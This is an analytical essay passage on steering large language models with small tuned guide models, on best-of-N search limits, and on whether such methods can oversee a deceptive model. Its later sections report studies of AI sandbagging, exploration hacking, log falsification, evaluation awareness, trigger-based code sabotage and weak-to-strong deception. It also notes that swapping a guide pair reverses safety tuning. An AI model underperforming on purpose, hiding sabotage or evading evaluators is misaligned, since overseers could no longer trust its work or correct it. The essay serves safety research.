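Zhou and colleagues observe that any pair of tuned and untuned models can steer a large model, whether or not the tuning used human preferences. In experiments, the same formula has transferred politeness, refusal, Python programming, trivia, recent news, a rule about hash signs before an answer, and the habit of writing "Wait". Zhang and colleagues also list overriding safety filters among its earlier uses.

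Swapping the tuned and untuned small models reverses the effect. In the three-token example, the large model gave token A a probability of 0.6, and the guide pair lowered it to 0.28. After the swap, the factor for A is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and the probability of A rises to about 0.85. If tuning had taught the small model to avoid A because it begins a dangerous answer, the swapped pair would make dangerous answers more likely.

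A successful steering experiment therefore shows that a log-ratio can transfer a learned change from a small model to a large one, but not that the change was alignment, or that alignment transfers as well as formatting does. Steering can transfer changes other than alignment, but this alone is not an argument against it, since RLHF also trains a model towards whatever its raters reward. To judge steering, we need to know whether it ever pushes a model towards the intended aim on questions where the guide pair no longer gives a useful signal.

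### Two programs and a flaw the guide pair cannot detect

If a user asks for a program to manage a hospital's medication records, the large model might write a sound program, or one that is identical except for a flaw that on rare occasions assigns a patient the wrong dose. Both versions compile, include clear comments and pass the obvious tests. The small models are too weak for tuning to have changed the probability they assign to one version relative to the other.

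Write S for the log-ratio of the sound program and F for that of the flawed one. Under the steering formula,

odds of sound over flawed = (large model's odds) × exp(α × (S − F))

If S and F are both 12.4, the exponential equals 1 at any steering strength α. A large model that would have written the flawed version three times as often as the sound one will still do so. Searching with the log-ratio doesn't favor the sound version either, because the guide pair scores both drafts equally and the choice between them is random.

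Both small models could assign the flawed line a low probability without affecting the outcome, because the subtraction cancels whatever their predictions have in common. Tuning can influence the choice only if it shifted the small model's probabilities toward the sound program.

S and F would rarely be equal, and the difference might come from something irrelevant. If friendlier comments raise the flawed program's log-ratio by 0.3, steering multiplies its odds by 1.35 at α = 1 and by about 4.5 at α = 5. A developer who raised α to make the system safer would then make the flawed program more common.

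The guide pair can affect the choice indirectly, by influencing what the large model writes before the program. That text may affect which program follows. Suppose the large model begins with a list of possible safety problems 20% of the time. It writes the sound program 90% of the time after such a list and 50% of the time otherwise. Without steering, 58% of its programs are sound. If the guide pair multiplies the odds of beginning with the list by 10, the large model does so about 71% of the time, and about 79% of its programs are sound, even though the guide pair cannot tell the programs apart.

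This is the most plausible way for steering to produce something like alignment transfer, and the mechanism does occur in long reasoning, where a guide that was often wrong itself got the large model to check its work. But the rise from 58% to 79% depends on the large model writing better programs after it has listed safety problems. If it wrote the sound program half the time regardless of what came before, the same steering would make no difference. A large model with a hidden aim might list the problems and still write the flawed program.

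### Whether a small model could carry the values

A defender of steering could accept all this and still think the method promising, because people's basic values may be much simpler than the skills needed to act on them. A child who can't program can still understand that a hospital's software should not harm patients. If a 3B model can learn what people want, perhaps it can supply the values while a far stronger model supplies the skills.

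The argument rests on three premises: a small model can represent the relevant values, the strong model has the competence, and, once steered, the strong model uses that competence to serve those values, even where the small model cannot follow its work. Song and colleagues' experiments give some support to the first two. They tuned their 3B model only on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, leaving out mathematics and code, and its scores in both subjects fell. An automatic judge rated the large models that continued from its openings as much more helpful and harmless, and their scores in mathematics and code did not fall. Mitchell and colleagues' results count somewhat against the first premise, since a larger tuned model contributed more to helpfulness, although helpfulness depends partly on skill rather than values.

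The third premise is untested. Song and colleagues measured values on conversations whose quality a 3B model can largely judge, and competence on problems with known answers. A model could do well on both kinds of test without using its programming skill to consider whether a program might hurt someone. When a customer asks an honest engineer for safe software, the engineer's commitment to that request guides thousands of technical decisions that the customer will never understand. Steering can convey the request through the words the guide pair favours, but it doesn't change the strong model's weights, so the commitment must already be in them.

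Researchers could test this with a setup close to the two programs. They would choose coding tasks with subtle vulnerabilities, confirm that the guide pair's log-ratio cannot distinguish secure solutions from insecure ones, and steer several large models that differ in how often they write secure code unprompted. If steering towards general harmlessness made all of them write secure code more often, and had a larger effect than a prompt asking for care, the third premise would have some support. If only the models that already tended to write secure code improved, the improvement would come from the large model's own values.

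## Whether good answers must already exist in the strong model

Search with the log-ratio returns a text that the large model wrote, so it succeeds only if a good answer appears among the drafts and the guide pair picks it out. If every program the large model writes is flawed, even a perfect guide cannot return a sound one. If one program in sixteen is sound, a guide that cannot distinguish sound programs from flawed ones will probably discard it.

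### How often a good answer appears

Coverage is the probability p that the large model gives a good answer without steering. Among N independent samples, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Coverage | Chance of a good answer in 16 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 29 |
| 1% | 15% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.0016% | about 3 million |

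Each tenfold drop in coverage requires about ten times as many samples. If the model never writes a good answer, more sampling doesn't help.

The same limit appears in the KL divergence of the selected answers from the model's ordinary ones. Many papers had given its value for best-of-N as log N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. The formula comes from ordering the model's possible answers from lowest score to highest and giving each a position between 0 and 1, so that a single sample is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of N samples then lands at position u with density N × u^(N−1), and the divergence of that density from a flat one is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. In a real model each answer takes up a stretch of the line, and selection cannot favour one end of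 a stretch over the other, so the true divergence is smaller. With two equally likely answers it never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large N is.

For N = 16, the limit on divergence is about 1.8 nats (units based on natural logarithms). If 1% of a model's answers are good, restricting it to those answers and changing nothing else requires a divergence of log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. The limit reaches 4.6 nats when N is about 270, close to the 299 samples in the table.

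A comparison with the original model can hide this shortfall. Beirami and colleagues also proved that best-of-N beats a single sample from the same model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94% for N = 16, because the best of 17 samples has 16 chances in 17 of being among the 16. The same limit applies to a model whose answers are nearly all bad. At 1% coverage, best-of-16 returns a bad answer at least 85% of the time, but it may still win 94% of its comparisons because it returns the least bad of its 16 samples.

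### Choosing piece by piece

Chunk-level beam search can move further from the original model because it selects several times within one answer. For the version that keeps a single draft, Beirami and colleagues showed that the limit on divergence is multiplied by the expected number of chunks. An answer of ten chunks, each chosen from 16 continuations, can therefore move up to 18 nats from the original model. They also report that this approach generally needs about a tenth as many samples to reach a similar balance between reward and divergence.

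Suppose a good answer needs ten correct steps, and the large model gets each one right 63% of the time. Only about 1% of its complete answers are good, so best-of-16 finds one 15% of the time. A search that tries two continuations at every step, with a guide that always recognises the correct one, gets all ten right 23% of the time while generating only as much text as two complete answers. With 16 continuations per step, which takes as much text as best-of-16, the search almost never fails.

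The improvement depends on the difficulty being spread across the steps of the answer. If nine steps are easy and the tenth needs an idea the model produces 1% of the time, a sample of 16 continuations at that step includes the idea 15% of the time, the same as with 16 complete answers. The guide also has to judge correctly ten times instead of once. If it chooses the correct step 90% of the time, the answer is right only 35% of the time, even when a correct continuation is always available.

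### Whether the guide recognises a good answer

A guide adds nothing if its scores are unrelated to whether an answer is good. If 1% of the strong model's answers are good, such a guide's pick is in effect a random sample, so it is good 1% of the time whether the guide chooses from 16 answers or 16,000. Sixteen answers include a good one 15% of the time, but the guide then usually picks a bad one.

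A moderately reliable guide also does poorly when good answers are rare. Suppose it approves 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and the system picks at random among the approved answers. At 1% coverage, it approves 1 good answer for every 11 bad ones. Best-of-16 then returns a good answer about 7% of the time, and unlimited sampling raises that only to 8.3%. For half of the selected answers to be good, the guide could approve at most about 0.9% of bad answers at 1% coverage, and 0.09% at 0.1% coverage. Because rarer good answers require a more accurate guide, sampling alone cannot make up for low coverage.

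Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a general form of this relationship. They compare the system with an ideal model and measure coverage by a coefficient C. For each answer the ideal model might write, they divide its probability under the ideal model by its probability under the large model, and C is the average of that ratio over the ideal model's answers. If the ideal model writes only good answers, in the same proportions as the large model does, C is 1/p, so 1% coverage gives a C of 100. They measure the scorer's error by ε², its average squared error on the large model's ordinary answers. Whatever method selects the answers, there is some task on which its expected quality falls short of the ideal model's by at least

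¼ × √(C × ε²)

If quality is measured from 0 to 1 and the typical error is 0.05, the shortfall is at least 0.125 when C is 100 and at least 0.05 when C is 16. The formula multiplies the coverage term by the scorer's error, so a developer with an inaccurate scorer needs a large model that already writes good answers often. The proof takes the scorer as given, so it also applies when the log-ratio supplies the scores.

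### When searching harder lowers quality

Drawing more samples makes a good answer more likely to appear, but it also gives the scorer more chances to make a serious mistake. The answer with the highest score is often the one whose quality the scorer overestimates most. When the true quality of the chosen answer falls as more samples are drawn, researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

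The upper bound that Huang and colleagues derived for best-of-N contains both effects. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, with quality between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

C/N + √(N × ε²)

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases. With C = 10 and a typical error ε = 0.001, the sum is about 0.63 at N = 16, 0.04 at N = 740 and 0.10 at N = 10,000. The best N depends on C and ε, which a developer may not know and which can differ between prompts.

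Huang and colleagues then measured the effect with Phi-3-Mini, Microsoft's small language model, and four reward models that scored its answers. They generated 20,000 answers to each problem and repeatedly selected from random subsets of them. The tests included grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and harder contest-style mathematics (MATH). They compared best-of-8,192 with their more cautious method, Inference-Time Pessimism, which penalises choices that move far from Phi-3-Mini's distribution. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to Phi-3-Mini without selection.

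| Size of the scorer | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, cautious method | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

With the smallest scorer, choosing among N answers to a word problem improved accuracy when N was small, but at N = 8,192 it gave worse results than taking the first answer. The larger scorers found correct answers among samples from the same model, so correct answers must have been available and the smallest scorer failed to recognize them. A better scorer helped more than a more cautious selection method, whose advantage over best-of-N was often within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues attribute this small advantage to the tasks, since their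 theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal when every answer is either right or wrong.

Block later revisited the theory with Ved Sriraman in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). They argue that win rate is the meaningful measure for open-ended answers, because people compare answers and never assign them a true numerical quality. They measure the scorer's error by how often it disagrees with the true preference between two typical answers from the large model. By these measures, best-of-N is optimal when N is chosen well. It still over-optimizes when N is large, and they propose a modified version whose guarantee does not weaken as N grows. The two papers reach different conclusions about which selection method is best, but in both, the number of samples needed depends on how much the large model's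 answers overlap with the ideal model's.

A scorer can order most pairs of answers correctly and still rank every good answer below every bad one. Suppose 1% of answers are good, and the scorer orders the bad answers perfectly but ranks the good ones below all of them. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one good and one bad answer, so the scorer is right on about 98% of pairs. Best-of-N with this scorer returns a good answer only if all N samples are good. A guide's average accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that it will recognise rare good ones.

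Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that true quality changes direction at most once as N increases. Their theorem covers any bounded measure of true quality, which seems too broad. Suppose the good answers are those scoring between the 50th and 60th percentiles, plus the top 1%. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 11% of the time with one sample, 13% with two, 9% with seven and 26% with thirty, which is two changes of direction. A single peak is probably the usual pattern, but a developer who finds one cannot be sure that quality won't rise again at larger N.

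Khalaf and colleagues also provide HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best setting for a search. It takes true rewards as input, along with the scorer's rewards. That is reasonable for a chatbot whose answers people can rate, but developers have no true rewards for work that no human can judge.

### What adding logits can and cannot supply

Proxy-tuning changes the large model's token probabilities directly, so it can make a token likely even if the large model would rarely produce it. Suppose the large model gives a token a probability of 0.001, and tuning the small model raised that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 and lowered the others in proportion. The steered probability is then about 0.09 at a steering strength of 1 and 0.91 at a strength of 2. Selecting among 16 tokens sampled from the unsteered large model could raise the probability to 0.016 at most.

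But the small model must have learned to prefer the token. If tuning left all the small model's probabilities at that position unchanged, the token's probability in the large model stays at 0.001 at any steering strength. The four hash signs in the proxy-tuning experiment carried over to the large model because the small one had learned to write them.

Steering can also raise coverage indirectly by changing how an answer begins. Song and colleagues, for example, had a 3B model write the first lines. The small model doesn't need to know the answer, but the large model must be able to produce it from that opening.

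### Criticism from a weaker model

Another way to change what the large model writes is to tell it, in words, what may be wrong with its first attempt. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* with Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion). Phi-4 answered a question, Phi-4-mini criticised the answer, and Phi-4 revised it in response. The critic could suggest checking a boundary case or a missing condition without having to solve the problem or decide whether the answer was right.

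The team used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. They ran up to 16 independent attempts per question and reported pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of the first k final answers is correct. They also reused a single critique for all the attempts. The "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, if one existed, and the "worst" had done the reverse.

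| Method | GPQA, pass@1 | GPQA, pass@4 | GPQA, pass@16 | IFEval, pass@1 | IFEval, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 alone, sampled again | 50.5% | 74.8% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 77.8% |
| Phi-4-mini criticises each answer | 52.0% | 77.3% | 90.4% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| Best critique, reused | 51.5% | 80.3% | 92.4% | 73.8% | 90.9% |
| Random critique, reused | 52.0% | 72.2% | 87.4% | 71.3% | 88.5% |
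| Worst critique, reused | 51.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |

Phi-4 alone got about 16% of the GPQA questions wrong in all 16 attempts. Selection cannot help with these questions, because there is no correct candidate to choose. Criticism from a small model reduced that share to under 10%, so such a model can help a large one reach answers that it seldom or never gave when asked repeatedly.

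The increase in pass@16 from 83.8% to 90.4% is weak evidence of better judgement. Pass@16 counts a question as solved if any of 16 answers is correct, so it doesn't measure whether anyone could pick out the correct one. It also rewards variety, because GPQA questions have four options and random guessing would score 99% on pass@16 but only 25% on pass@1. Criticism may have raised pass@16 partly by making Phi-4 change its answer more often. For a single answer, which is what a user normally receives, the gain was 1.5 points, or about three questions out of 198.

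On GPQA with four attempts, the worst critique left Phi-4 6.6 points below resampling, but with 16 attempts the difference was only half a point. Jin and colleagues needed the correct answers to identify the best and worst critiques, so the comparison shows that critique quality matters, but not how a supervisor could recognise a good critique.

The IFEval results are better evidence, because the first answer improved by 10.5 points without any selection among several answers. But even the worst critique gave better results than none, and a random critique of a different attempt helped nearly as much as one written for the answer itself. The critiques may mainly have prompted Phi-4 to reread the instructions. The experiment never has Phi-4 revise its answer without a critic, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the small model and how much from a second attempt.

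Jin and colleagues repeated the test with two reasoning models on 60 contest problems. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which solved 40% of the problems on its own, raised the pass@1 of an 8-billion-parameter one from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

They also trained strong models to give, without a critique, the answers they would give after reading a helpful one. On IFEval, average accuracy over eight samples rose from 61.6% to as high as 68.7%. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best point in training but fell back to 39.3% by the end. The training relied on answer keys, because it kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct. The peak came from checking repeatedly on the test questions. This is useful evidence that criticism can improve a model's weights as well as its drafts, but not that a supervisor could do this on tasks it cannot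 mark.

### Latent knowledge and sampled answers

Steering depends on what the large model already knows, and so does training on weak labels, according to the elicitation account of weak-to-strong generalization. But training can use a distinction the model represents internally even if its answers seldom reflect it, whereas search requires the knowledge to appear in the answers.

A model that learned to program from public code might write secure programs only one time in a thousand, even if its internal activity clearly separates secure code from insecure code. Weak labels could then teach the model to report that distinction, as the linear probes of 2023 suggest. But best-of-16 would produce a secure program only 1.6% of the time, and the guide pair would still have to recognise it.

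A model that can classify programs correctly still has to learn to write them. Developers would typically use the classifier as a reward model and train the writing model on its scores. This training also relies on the writing model's own samples, so it progresses slowly when good answers are rare. Huang and colleagues note that coverage is also central to the theory of training on preferences. But training keeps each improvement, whereas steering starts from the same low share of good answers for every new prompt. If a model learned to reproduce the results of a perfect best-of-16 search, its share of good answers would rise from 1% to 15% after one round and to 92% after two.

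Search can also succeed where the strong model has no latent knowledge to elicit. A model might write a valid proof once in a thousand attempts without representing any difference between that proof and the failed ones. Weak labels would then have no knowledge to elicit, but a program that checks proofs could find the valid one among several thousand samples. Sampling is very effective when checking is reliable and takes little compute.

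The assumption that good answers already exist in the strong model is a limitation, but I don't expect it to be the decisive one for oversight. A model capable enough to worry about will probably be able to produce a sound program at least some of the time. Recognizing that program is harder, and a pair of small models is unlikely to do it well. A developer could combine the approaches by training the strong model on weak labels to judge answers, then letting it choose among its own samples. The strong model would then recognize good answers through its own generalization, which is studied in the training experiments but plays no part in steering with a small guide.

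A developer can measure coverage only on tasks where someone can grade the answers. On harder tasks, nobody knows whether 10% of the answers are good or one in a million, so nobody knows how many samples are enough. A low rate of good answers may mean the model cannot do better or is deliberately withholding better ones, and sampling alone does not distinguish the two.

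## What steering offers against a strong model that deceives

A model that has no better answer and a model that withholds one can write the same text. But a mistaken model makes about as many errors whether or not anyone checks its work, while a deceptive strong model behaves well where it expects a check and pursues another aim where it does not. To tell them apart, an experimenter could set the same task twice, once with signs that an expert will review the answer and once without. The comparison fails if the model recognises the experiment, because a deceptive model will then behave well both times.

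### Deception and test awareness in current models

Evaluators have seen parts of this behaviour in leading models, mostly in situations they built to provoke it. In one 2025 test reported in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 deceived by falsifying a log 3.4% of the time when the instructions simply gave it a goal, and 21% of the time when they stated the goal in strong terms, such as that nothing else mattered. In some evaluations, GPT-5 also underperformed on purpose to avoid losing capabilities that served a long-term goal. In 48% of samples it reasoned about how the test would grade its work. Because the goals in the log test came from the instructions, the test shows that GPT-5 can deceive in pursuit of a goal someone gives it, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has a hidden aim of its own.

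Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, tested whether frontier models would think of resisting their training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour a model tries, so a model could resist training by never trying the behaviour developers want. Given enough information about their training, current models sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back in this way, and did so more often when they found the information in their environment than when it was in the prompt. Jang and colleagues think the models can already work out such a plan and that the main thing missing is the inclination to act on it.

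The UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. It also tested whether the models could tell an evaluation from real use. Good behaviour in a simulation is reassuring only if the model could not tell, or did not care, that it was in one.

This problem has become harder to ignore. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It says its results should be weighed alongside findings on evaluation awareness, and it has a section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 for both sabotage capability and evaluation awareness. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports second-hand that Apollo Research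 could not assess that model properly and gave the model's awareness of being tested as a reason.

### Five premises of the case for steering

Someone who wants to use steering against a deceptive model can argue as follows.

1. The small models are too weak to scheme, so their log-ratio is a signal the developer can trust.
2. The log-ratio separates harmful text from harmless text.
3. The strong model offers harmless text that steering can choose or promote.
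4. The strong model cannot write harmful text that the guide pair scores well.
5. Changing the text changes what the system does.

If all five are true, the guide pair blocks the harmful text whatever the strong model's aims, so the developer never has to find out what they are. This is attractive because nobody has a dependable way to read a model's aims.

Small models are probably too weak to scheme on their own. Jang and colleagues argue that to resist training, a model must recognise that it is in training, tend to reason strategically, work out a plan, act on it, and keep to it while training pushes the other way. GPT-2, which Zhou and colleagues used as a guide, is unlikely even to recognise that it is in training.

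But a small model can follow a rule that it could never have devised. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models with only 18 million parameters to apply 32 simple functions to short strings of numbers when the prompt contained a password. They trained the same models to leave the numbers unchanged for 16 of those functions when the password was missing. Someone with access to the data used for tuning a guide pair could plant a similar rule, such as a preference for an insecure software library whenever a certain company's name appears. The log-ratio would then include the rule, because the tuning introduced it. Whether the guide can be trusted therefore depends on who trained it and on what data, as well as on its size.

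Guides also become harder to trust as they become more useful. A guide that could judge a hospital's medication program, for example, would need much of the ability that makes scheming possible.

The evidence that a small model's signal separates harmful from harmless text, including the experiments of Hu and colleagues, comes from steering models that were not hiding anything. A guide pair's benchmark accuracy may not predict how often it would push against a deceptive model's harmful answers. Suppose a pair correctly prefers the harmless text in 95 of 100 test cases. It would push against about 95% of the strong model's harmful answers if those were spread evenly over similar cases, but against none of them if the model did harm only in cases like the other five, as with the two medication programs that had equal log-ratios.

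Whether search can find harmless text depends on more than coverage, the average share of the strong model's drafts that are harmless. Suppose half of the medication programs a model writes are flawed. If it introduces the flaw at random, 16 drafts will almost certainly include a sound one. But if it follows some rule of its own and introduces the flaw every time for half of the hospitals, all 16 drafts for those hospitals will be flawed, and search will have no sound draft to choose. A developer who measured coverage across many hospitals would get 50% in both cases.

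A strong model can also write harmful text that looks like good work. Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to write faulty code whenever a task included a line importing Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for safety evaluations. Its code passed about 20% of test cases with that line and about 65% without it. The faulty code ran without errors but contained logical bugs. The model discussed its underperformance in its private reasoning and gave an innocent-looking justification in its public answer. Nobody scored this code with a guide pair, but tuning a small model usually rewards features such as clean layout and a plausible explanation, and the faulty code could have had both.

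The text did contain clues, because when Jang and colleagues had gpt-5-mini rate how suspicious the code and its justification looked, the ratings reliably separated the saboteur from smaller models that were merely less able. But gpt-5-mini is far more capable than a typical guide, and the researchers asked it to look for sabotage. Even when a guide pair gives harmful text a low score, a strong model can still write it if it assigns that text a high enough probability.

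When a system acts by writing commands, changing its text directly changes what it does. If steering replaces a command that deletes a patient's record with one that displays it, the record survives. But the harm does not always show in the command. Jang and colleagues gave another model a search tool for biology questions and trained it to do badly in evaluations by searching for something vague, such as "biology studies", when it needed to search for a virus by name. The wording of these queries is harmless, so a guide that penalises harmful wording would not penalise them.

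A model with an aim can also retry a blocked action, which a model that merely makes mistakes has no tendency to do. If steering blocks a harmful action nine times out of ten, a model that makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Deception that grows with the gap between models

The premise about separating harmful from harmless text is weakest if a strong model misbehaves mostly in the cases its supervisor cannot judge. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested for this pattern, which they call weak-to-strong deception, in strong models trained by weak ones.

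Their main task was to pick the more harmless of two answers. They used 4,000 pairs to tune each model on correct labels, had the weak model label another 4,000 pairs for the strong model to learn from, and kept 4,000 pairs for testing. The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. For each pairing of weak and strong model, the team trained three versions of the strong one:

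- with no conflict, on the weak model's harmlessness labels alone;
- with an explicit conflict, where an extra penalty pushed the student further towards the harmful answer whenever it already leaned that way;
- with an implicit conflict, where the student also trained on 4,000 correctly labelled examples of helpfulness, an aim that sometimes competes with harmlessness.

A conflicting aim usually costs some accuracy on the original one. Yang and colleagues call this cost the conflict tax and measured where it fell. They counted a case as known to a model if the version tuned on correct labels gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.75. The deception score is

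deception score = (cases lost to the conflict that the strong model knows and the weak model does not) / (all cases lost to the conflict)

where a lost case is one that the student got right without the conflict and wrong with it. If the conflict cost a student 200 correct answers and 70 of them were cases known only to the strong model, the score would be 0.35. Ideally it would be close to zero. A student has little excuse for failing on questions it understands, and the supervisor cannot notice these failures.

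In the experiments, every deception score was around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 as the supervisor. The score rose as the student became stronger and fell as the supervisor became stronger, with the other model held fixed. Part of the rise is expected, because a stronger student knows more that its supervisor does not. But with GPT-2 XL as the supervisor, the score grew faster than the share of cases in which the student knew something the supervisor did not. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

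They then tried preference optimization, in which the student learns which answer the supervisor preferred but not how confident the supervisor was. The pattern was the same, including with Mistral-7B and Llama-3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Comparing Llama-3-8B with the more capable Llama-3.1-8B suggested that capability matters more than size.

### Whether the students were deceiving

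Yang and colleagues suggest that the student perceives what its supervisor does and does not know. In the explicit-conflict version of the main task, the loss can produce much of the pattern without this. Write w for the probability the supervisor gives to the harmless answer, and c for the strength of the conflict. When the student leans towards the harmful answer, the two penalties together are smallest when its probability for the harmless answer is

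w / (1 + c)

The team set c to 0.5. Suppose a student starts on the harmful side. If the supervisor is confident, with w at 0.9, training draws the student towards 0.6, which returns it to the harmless answer. If w is 0.6, training draws it towards 0.4, and it stays on the harmful side. The dividing line is w = 0.75, and the team also counts cases below that value as unknown to the supervisor. A student would therefore tend to stay on the harmful side where the supervisor is unsure, even if it had no idea what the supervisor knows.

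This calculation doesn't carry over to preference optimization, where the student receives no probabilities. But a weak supervisor's preferences are wrong most often on cases it does not understand, so the student's training supports harmlessness least on those cases. This could also explain why one remedy failed. Yang and colleagues kept only the examples that the supervisor had labelled correctly with high confidence, expecting this to hide the supervisor's weak spots from the student, but the deception score did not reliably fall. They suspect a deeper mechanism by which the student infers the supervisor's limits. A simpler possibility is that filtering removed all the training examples from the cases the supervisor did not know, so nothing in the harmlessness data taught the student the right answer on them.

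Bootstrapping through an intermediate model did help. With Mistral-7B as the final student, it raised accuracy and consistently lowered the deception score, probably because the intermediate model can handle some cases that the weakest one cannot. The deception scores remained well above zero.

Yang and colleagues also looked for deception without any conflict, by comparing students trained on weak labels with students trained on correct ones. Stronger students again failed more often on cases that only they knew, but the team accepts that wrong labels alone could cause this. Each experiment was run only once because of the cost. In the preference experiments, students of the two smallest supervisors did worse than their supervisors, so those runs had little weak-to-strong generalization for deception to undermine.

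"Deception" is therefore a strong word for these results, which show where the model makes errors but not why. The pattern is still a problem for supervision, because a human who reviews the model's work will find the errors in familiar cases and miss the ones in unfamiliar cases, whether or not the model intends this.

### What a frozen model avoids and what it keeps

All of these experiments change the strong model's weights. Steering doesn't, so it cannot produce weak-to-strong deception in this way. Training on the judgments of raters who prefer wrong answers that look right makes such answers more likely, and over many examples the model may learn which mistakes the raters miss. If a guide pair prefers such an answer, the steered system writes it once, but the strong model learns nothing about the guide's weaknesses. The best argument for using steering on a deceptive model is that poor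 supervision at least doesn't make the strong model worse.

However, the strong model may already have the problem before steering. Developers usually tune a large model for several aims at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, using the judgements of human raters who cannot assess everything it writes. If that tuning concentrates the model's failures in cases the raters don't understand, steering starts from a model with those failures. A guide pair weaker than the raters is unlikely to give a useful signal there. A larger guide pair might cover more of these cases, by analogy with bootstrapping, but Yang and colleagues did not test steering.

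Freezing the weights also preserves whatever aims the strong model has. Steering lasts only while the guide pair runs, so an operator who turns the pair off to save computation gets the original model, as does a thief who copies only the strong model's weights. If a reviewer catches the steered system deceiving, the developer can retune the guide pair to avoid that kind of text, but the tendency behind it remains in the strong model. Training the strong model on its steered answers could make the correction last, but would bring back the risk of training it on the guide's mistakes.

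Training does not reliably remove an unwanted aim either. Jang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and others taught models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Reinforcement learning without the trigger then largely failed to remove the behaviour.

### Abilities that a model withholds

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a form of deception that researchers can study fairly directly, because they can build a model that hides an ability and then check whether a method recovers it. A model might sandbag on a safety evaluation to appear less dangerous, or on alignment research to keep it from succeeding.

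Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, such as one with a billion parameters. Then they tried to recover the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When trained on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B, the locked model did better than Llama-7B but stayed well short of its real ability, however many examples it saw.

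The team also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to tell which answers are correct. In programming, it recovered most of the model's ability when the model's ordinary answers were good enough. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a problem, so reinforcement learning found too few correct answers to reinforce. Search with a log-ratio draws on the same ordinary answers and has a further disadvantage, because it cannot use a rare success on one prompt to improve its answers to the next.

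Models can also resist reinforcement learning by following a strategy. Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to fail four-option biology questions in two ways. When the model was trained to pick a wrong answer, reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. When it was trained to pick the shortest answer, its accuracy did not change, even though it followed this strategy only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for picking a wrong answer. A fixed rule that ignores the question leaves little variation for rewards to reinforce. The model that wrote buggy code when it saw the Inspect import also resisted reinforcement learning when the researchers had trained it to do so for long enough.

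About 100 steps of training on correct examples undid that behaviour, and the 14B model then wrote code as well with the import line as without it. The researchers took the examples from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and kept only the high-scoring ones. Checked work from a weaker model can therefore restore a stronger model's hidden ability, but this experiment did so by changing the stronger model's weights. Nobody has shown that a guide pair could do the same for one answer at a time. A small model that writes the opening lines might get a simple sandbagger to stop underperforming, much as a demonstration in the prompt might, but results from prompting are not encouraging.

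The best test of prompting is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose ("sandbagged"), and a second team had to identify those two. After 160 hours of prompting the models, reading transcripts and probing internal activity, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. It flagged all three normal models and missed one of the sandbagging ones. The sandbagging models were harder to detect when the first team had trained them to imitate the outputs of a real weaker model.

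Training worked better here too. Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers on that task, although the team tested this on one of them only after the game had ended. But it also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging, by 10 points in one case, so an improvement does not prove that a model was hiding something. The demonstration also had to come from the same task. One sandbagger underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges, and demonstrations from other tasks barely improved its scores on them. A supervisor of a superhuman model would often have no correct demonstration of the task that matters.

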